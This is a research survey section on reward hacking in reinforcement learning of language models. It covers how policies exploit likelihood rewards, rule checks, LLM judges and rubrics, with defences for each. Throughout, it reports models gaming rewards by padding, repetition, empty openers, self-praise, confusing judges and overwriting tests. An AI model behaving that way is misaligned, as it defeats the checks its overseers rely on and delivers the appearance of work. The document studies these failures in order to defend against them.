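Prediction rewards seem hard to game because the policy can't change the target. The next sentence of a web page stays the same whatever the policy does, whereas a policy might learn what a quality judge scores highly and write more of it. Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Writing-Zero*, a paper on training models to write, credit rule-based rewards with reducing reward hacking. However, *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) classes rewards derived from a reference as imperfect proxies, along with rubrics and learned judges, while treating the verifiers for mathematics and code as exact.

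The target is only part of what determines the reward, which also depends on the prompt, the policy's own text, the method of comparison and, in some cases, a subtracted baseline. A policy can exploit any of these other factors while the target stays fixed.

### Memorised text and clues in the prompt

Suppose the hidden text is a well-known passage that the policy memorised during pre-training. In the earlier example of a 300-token answer, a better thought raised the log-probability from −207.9 to −202.1. A thought that quoted the answer could give every token a probability of 0.99, for a total log-probability of −3.0. Recall would then improve the log-probability about 35 times as much as good reasoning did.

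Quoting a memorised passage in the thought raises the reward most when a separate model does the scoring. If the same model writes the thought and computes the probability, it already finds the passage easy to predict, so quoting it adds little. Exact-match rewards lack this protection because a correct token gets the same reward whether the model recalled it or reasoned its way to it. This is an argument rather than an experimental result, but Gurung and Lapata were concerned enough about the risk to choose novels published in 2024 or later. A program could also withhold the reward from any thought that shares a long run of words with the target.

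Some evidence suggests that policies exploit clues in the prompt. When each gap had only three options, the model trained on Golden Goose mostly worked by elimination. The policy that planned chapters of novels copied more from its inputs after training, but this is only suggestive because there was no control for copying like Ranard's. A trainer could go further and reward a plan only when it does better than a copied passage of the same length.

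### A baseline that gets worse

Information gain can rise because the model gets worse at predicting without a thought. If a token has a probability of 0.2 without a thought and 0.5 with one, the gain is 0.92. If training lowers the probability without a thought to 0.1, the gain rises to 1.61, even though the model predicts the token no better with the thought than it did before.

RLP's lagged baseline is meant to prevent artificial gains of this sort, but training wouldn't reinforce them anyway, because it compares thoughts within a group and the baseline cancels out.

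A reward with thresholds is more exposed to drift. Suppose the perplexity of a chapter without a plan drifted from 12.0 to 12.2. Under the bands that Gurung and Lapata used, a useless plan that left perplexity at 12.0 would then count as a 1.6% improvement and receive a reward of 0.9 out of 1. Their method avoids this by computing both perplexities with a frozen model. The danger is again theoretical, and freezing the scoring model is a simple defence.

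### Short guesses and padded answers

RLPT's prefix rule accepts a prediction that matches only the beginning of the real text, so a policy can get more reward by predicting less. Suppose the policy has a 60% chance of predicting the first clause of the next sentence correctly and, if it does, a 50% chance of also getting the second. Its average reward is 0.6 for predicting one clause and 0.3 for predicting both. RPT also encourages short predictions, since a second correct token adds no reward.

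This arithmetic implies that short guesses should earn more reward, but not how far a trained policy will shift toward them. Rewarding each correct clause would be a more direct remedy than telling the judge to require specific details. Attempting both clauses would then earn 0.9, and stopping early would earn 0.6.

Overlap scores can encourage padding. In RLVRR, the policy stuffed its responses with keywords when the reward ignored their order and number.

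Rewards that compare meanings instead of words can still be gamed. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (January 2026), Wang, Wang and colleagues trained models to compare two responses, write a critique and choose the better response. The models often chose correctly for bad reasons. Even Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a flawed critique in 26% of the cases where its choice was right. The researchers therefore added a reward for critiques that made the same points as a human reviewer's, as judged by another language model.

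The first measure of similarity was recall, the share of the human's points that the policy's critique covered. The policy learned to write too many criticisms, which raised the training reward but lowered benchmark scores. If a human made two points and the policy makes ten that include both, its recall is 1. F1, which replaced recall, also accounts for precision, the share of the policy's points that match the human's. The same critique has a precision of 0.2 and an F1 of 0.33.

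After longer training, the policy also learned to game F1 by repeating identical critiques. The paper doesn't explain why this worked, but one possibility is that the comparison counted every copy. Suppose the human makes two points, and the policy's critique makes one point that matches and one that doesn't. Its F1 is 0.5, but the reward required more than 0.5. If the policy writes the matching point four times and every copy counts, precision rises to 0.8 and F1 to 0.62, which earns the full reward.

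Wang and colleagues responded by telling the comparison model to check for repetition first. They also gave no credit for a critique when the final choice was wrong. Without that second rule, the critique reward stagnated or declined late in training. The rule's effect on accuracy was smaller than the paper suggests. The paper reports an average of 64.8% for the full method and 62.8% without the rule, but the full method's seven scores average 63.4%.

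The recall result also shows why testing a reward on existing examples isn't enough. In a preliminary test on 49 critiques, recall computed by Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most accurate measure, agreeing with human labels 94% of the time. But those critiques came from models that had not yet been trained on the measure.

### When the judge of a match is wrong

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes a much cruder failure, in which the policy collapsed during training into writing only openers such as "Solution" or "Thought process:". The judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, kept rewarding these openers even though it had a reference answer to compare with each response. With some judges, even a single colon could earn a reward.

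Su and colleagues had found that this judge agreed closely with GPT-4o about whether answers matched a reference. The two findings are compatible because ordinary models rarely answer a question with the word "Solution". Reinforcement learning searches for outputs that score well, so it can find ones that don't appear in samples of normal answers.

In experiments with *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for models that carry out tasks using software tools, the policy learned to insert increasingly complex code into its actions. This overwhelmed the judge model and led it to approve failed attempts. Adding a general check on style stopped this.

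Wrongly accepting an answer is usually more dangerous than wrongly rejecting one. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) cites earlier work in which false rejections slowed learning. A false acceptance rewards a wrong answer, which the policy can then repeat. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* measured the harm by training a 4-billion-parameter policy against deliberately degraded verifiers while an exact verifier scored every rollout. In every replication, training against one of the degraded verifiers produced a policy with less true reward than training on the exact score, and the loss was statistically significant in most of them. A second overly lenient verifier reduced true reward even more.

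*Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* found that an exploit tied to one particular answer stays within the training set, while one tied to a form of answer carries over to new questions. If a judge wrongly accepts one paraphrase of one sentence, the policy can't reuse that mistake elsewhere, but if the judge accepts "Solution" as an answer, the policy can write it after every prompt. This difference may explain why RLPT's small, inaccurate judge didn't ruin training, at least in short runs. The paper also found that a panel of judges doesn't correct a doubt that all its members share, so adding judges helps only if they have different weaknesses.

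A judge is easier to fool when it has no reference. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained Qwen3 models on their own verdicts about answers to school arithmetic problems, in a setting that suppressed reasoning. The share of answers the judge passed rose from 72% to 94%, while true accuracy stayed at 20%. Having the judge commit to its own answer before grading, which gave it a reference, cut the share of wrong answers it accepted from 71.9% to 1.2%. This defence works very well for arithmetic, but it requires a problem that the judge can solve, so it can't be used for a story, which has no correct answer.

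### Rewarding the probability of the model's own words

A likelihood reward is much easier to exploit if it scores text that the policy writes. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, October 2026) showed this using requests with a countable constraint, such as ending every sentence with an emoji. A program checks whether the response meets the constraint but not whether it answers the request.

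Models gamed the reward severely when it depended only on the constraint check. Across five models and settings, the share of prompts with all constraints met rose from 27.0% to 44.9%, but quality as rated by GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 4.51 to 2.96 out of 10. One prompt asked for an explanation of a Python function without using any word more than five times, and the trained model's whole response was "config".

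Such responses are improbable answers to the request, so the researchers tried adding a bonus for probability:

$$r = r_{\text{check}} + 0.1 \exp\left(\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_t \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right)$$

Here $x$ is the request without its constraint, $y$ is the policy's response, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning. The response gets the bonus only if it meets at least one constraint. The table gives the results for Qwen3-1.7B.

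| Training | Constraints met (%) | Quality | Log-probability per token | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2 | 3.98 | −1.50 | 485 |
| Rule check | 41.4 | 2.16 | −5.91 | 152 |
| Rule check and probability bonus | 36.8 | 1.91 | −0.68 | 1,677 |
| Rule check and probability band | 28.8 | 4.01 | −1.42 | 550 |

The bonus raised the log-probability but made quality even worse, because the policy learned to repeat itself. The fraction of unique two-token sequences in its responses fell from 0.71 to 0.18. The formula rewards repetition because it averages over tokens. Adding 1,192 tokens of repetition at −0.35 each to 485 ordinary tokens at −1.50 would raise a response's average from −1.50 to −0.68.

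The bonus was surprisingly small. It would be about 0.02 at a log-probability of −1.50 and 0.05 at −0.68, while meeting every constraint earned 1. But GRPO divides each reward's difference from the group mean by the group's standard deviation. When all eight rollouts meet the same constraints, their rewards differ only in the bonus, so it determines their advantages however small it is.

Methods such as VeriFree and RLP don't have this weakness in the same form. They measure the probability of a fixed text, and the policy can change only the thought that comes before it. Repetition in the policy's answer therefore doesn't make the target longer or more predictable. If the policy can't see or recall the target, a thought must improve the prediction to earn more on average. The result for the bonus therefore isn't evidence that rewarding the probability of a fixed reference makes writing repetitive.

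It does show that a rising log-probability is poor evidence of better writing, and that a policy will exploit whatever part of the calculation it controls. When the reference is fixed, the policy controls only the thought. The chapter plan with repeated promises of a sense of closure may be an example of a thought that helps prediction without being a good plan. Methods whose reward includes the probability of the policy's own answer need particular care. DARL has some protection because its bonus disappears once that answer is as probable as the reference.

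Yoon and colleagues fixed the problem in their own method by using a probability band instead of a bonus that keeps rising. Before training, the model writes one response to the request with its constraint and one to the request without it. The probabilities of these two responses set the band's lower and upper limits. A response inside the band gets a fixed bonus of 0.1 if it meets a constraint. A response below the band gets only the rule-check reward, and a response above it gets no reward.

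Both limits are necessary. Quality fell to 3.51 and responses grew to 780 tokens without the upper limit, and quality fell to 2.16 without the lower one. Across the five settings, the full method kept quality at 4.59 but achieved only 43% of the gain in constraints met. A stronger penalty for drifting from the original model was a worse compromise, because at the strength that restored the 1.7B model's quality, constraint satisfaction rose by less than one point.

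### What quality judges and rubrics reward

A quality judge can reward almost any superficial habit, including some that a fixed reference would never reward. Jia and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model to write, using a reward model that gives each response a single score. The writing model began to add explanations of how well its text met the request. These made up 417 of the 1,872 units in an average response (the paper doesn't specify whether the units are words, characters or tokens). With a judge that compared two responses and criticized them before scoring, explanations made up 58 of 1,292 units.

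A fixed target helps guard against such self-praise. A BLEU reward would penalize it because the reference wouldn't contain it, and most likelihood rewards would ignore it because they don't score the policy's own answer.

The policy trained on single scores also produced text that the researchers call gibberish, yet it scored 8.87 on WritingBench, higher than every other model they tested. On their own test it scored only 2.83, while the policy trained with the comparing judge scored 3.84. WritingBench results for other methods, including OPERA and DARL, therefore need support from a second test or human readers.

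As with the critiques, the scorer that did better on fixed examples led to worse results in training. The single-score model chose the better of two creative texts 64.7% of the time, compared with only 57.5% for the comparing judge. But the two training runs also used different algorithms, so the choice of scorer may not account for the whole difference in results. When training started from a model with SFT, human evaluators preferred the version trained with the comparing judge by only 28 to 18, with 120 ties.

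In *LongWriter-Zero*, Wu, Bai and colleagues (2025) train a model to write texts of thousands of words, combining a learned quality score with rewards for length and format. They report that the model used stock openings such as "Early morning" because they scored well, and added sophisticated-sounding words where they served no purpose. It also repeated slightly altered passages to reach the target length. If the target is 2,700 to 3,300 words, a complete piece of 1,500 words gets a length reward of 0.56, and padding it to 2,700 words raises the reward to 1.

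Better repetition checks reduced these habits but did not eliminate them. Despite the remaining gaming, the model improved greatly on the researchers' writing tests, and human evaluators generally preferred it to two strong competitors.

Rubrics give the judge more specific questions, but a policy can learn to satisfy the wording of each question. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on fiction with a fixed rubric. The training reward rose almost to its maximum, but the stories' win rate against the original model did not consistently improve. Repetition increased, and some stories contained strings of symbols or non-English tokens.

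In a separate test, they trained models on one criterion each, such as plot coherence. Scores on that criterion kept rising, but overall story quality peaked after about 100 steps and then fell. So they added a new criterion every 100 steps, with half the total weight on the newest, and had a judge compare stories in pairs. In a blind-order test, professional annotators preferred the resulting stories to those from the original model 70.5% of the time.

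How well a judge can score answers without comparing them depends heavily on the rubric's criteria. For health advice, a criterion might be whether an answer lists all the side effects of a treatment, which a judge can score fairly reliably from that answer alone. Replacing comparisons with absolute scores reduced the gain on the health test only from 14.6% to 13.4%, but it reduced the win rate in fiction from 73.9% to 55.7%.

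Other defences change the rubric. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly leaves out criteria at each step, so that a template aimed at one criterion is rewarded less often. When Motwani and colleagues tried it, the win rate rose from 57.5% to 65.7% on one fiction test but fell from 61.1% to 55.4% on another. *RubricArmor* (2026) fixes faults in the rubrics before training.

### Coverage and openness to gaming

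Rewards that cover more kinds of task generally give the policy more to exploit, but there are exceptions. The emoji check is exact and covers very little, yet training on it did more visible damage than training on some judges of whole stories. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) describes coding models that overwrite tests or alter the scoring program, and reasoning models that meet a verifier's criteria without doing the intended reasoning. The risk of gaming depends on how much of a good response the reward leaves unchecked, which is little for a numerical answer and almost everything for an emoji, and on how easily the policy can sacrifice the unchecked parts for a higher reward.

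The most useful general defence is to run a second, stricter check that isn't part of the reward and watch for its score to diverge from the reward. Zhou did this with hidden correct answers, and *Rubric Dropout* uses a stronger judge. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) instead plant known biases in a judge to identify when the policy starts to exploit them (*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*). The same test would work for a judge that matches predictions with real text.

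In the table, "argued" marks exploits that follow from how a reward works but for which the discussion above gives no experimental result.

| Reward | Tasks it covers | Known exploits | Defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule checks, including word overlap | Short answers, code, next tokens, multiple choice, countable constraints | Ignoring the request, tampering with tests, keyword padding; short guesses under prefix rules (argued) | Protected tests, ordered keywords, a band for the response's probability |
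| Likelihood rewards | Any task with a reference text, though results are strongest for short answers | Repetition when the score covers the policy's own text; copying from the prompt (suggestive evidence); quoting memorised text and weakening the baseline (argued) | A fixed target, recent texts, a frozen scoring model, a copied-text control |
| Matched-meaning judges | Sentences, explanations and critiques with a reference | Empty openers, confusing code, too many points, repeated points | F1 instead of recall, repetition and style checks, judges with different weaknesses |
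| Rubrics | Most tasks for which someone can write criteria | Templates, repetition, meeting the wording of a criterion at the expense of the whole | Pairwise comparison, new or randomly omitted criteria, repairing the rubric first |
| Holistic judges | Almost any task | Length, self-praise, stock openings, prestige words, convincing wrong answers | Pairwise comparison, repetition checks, having the judge answer first where possible |
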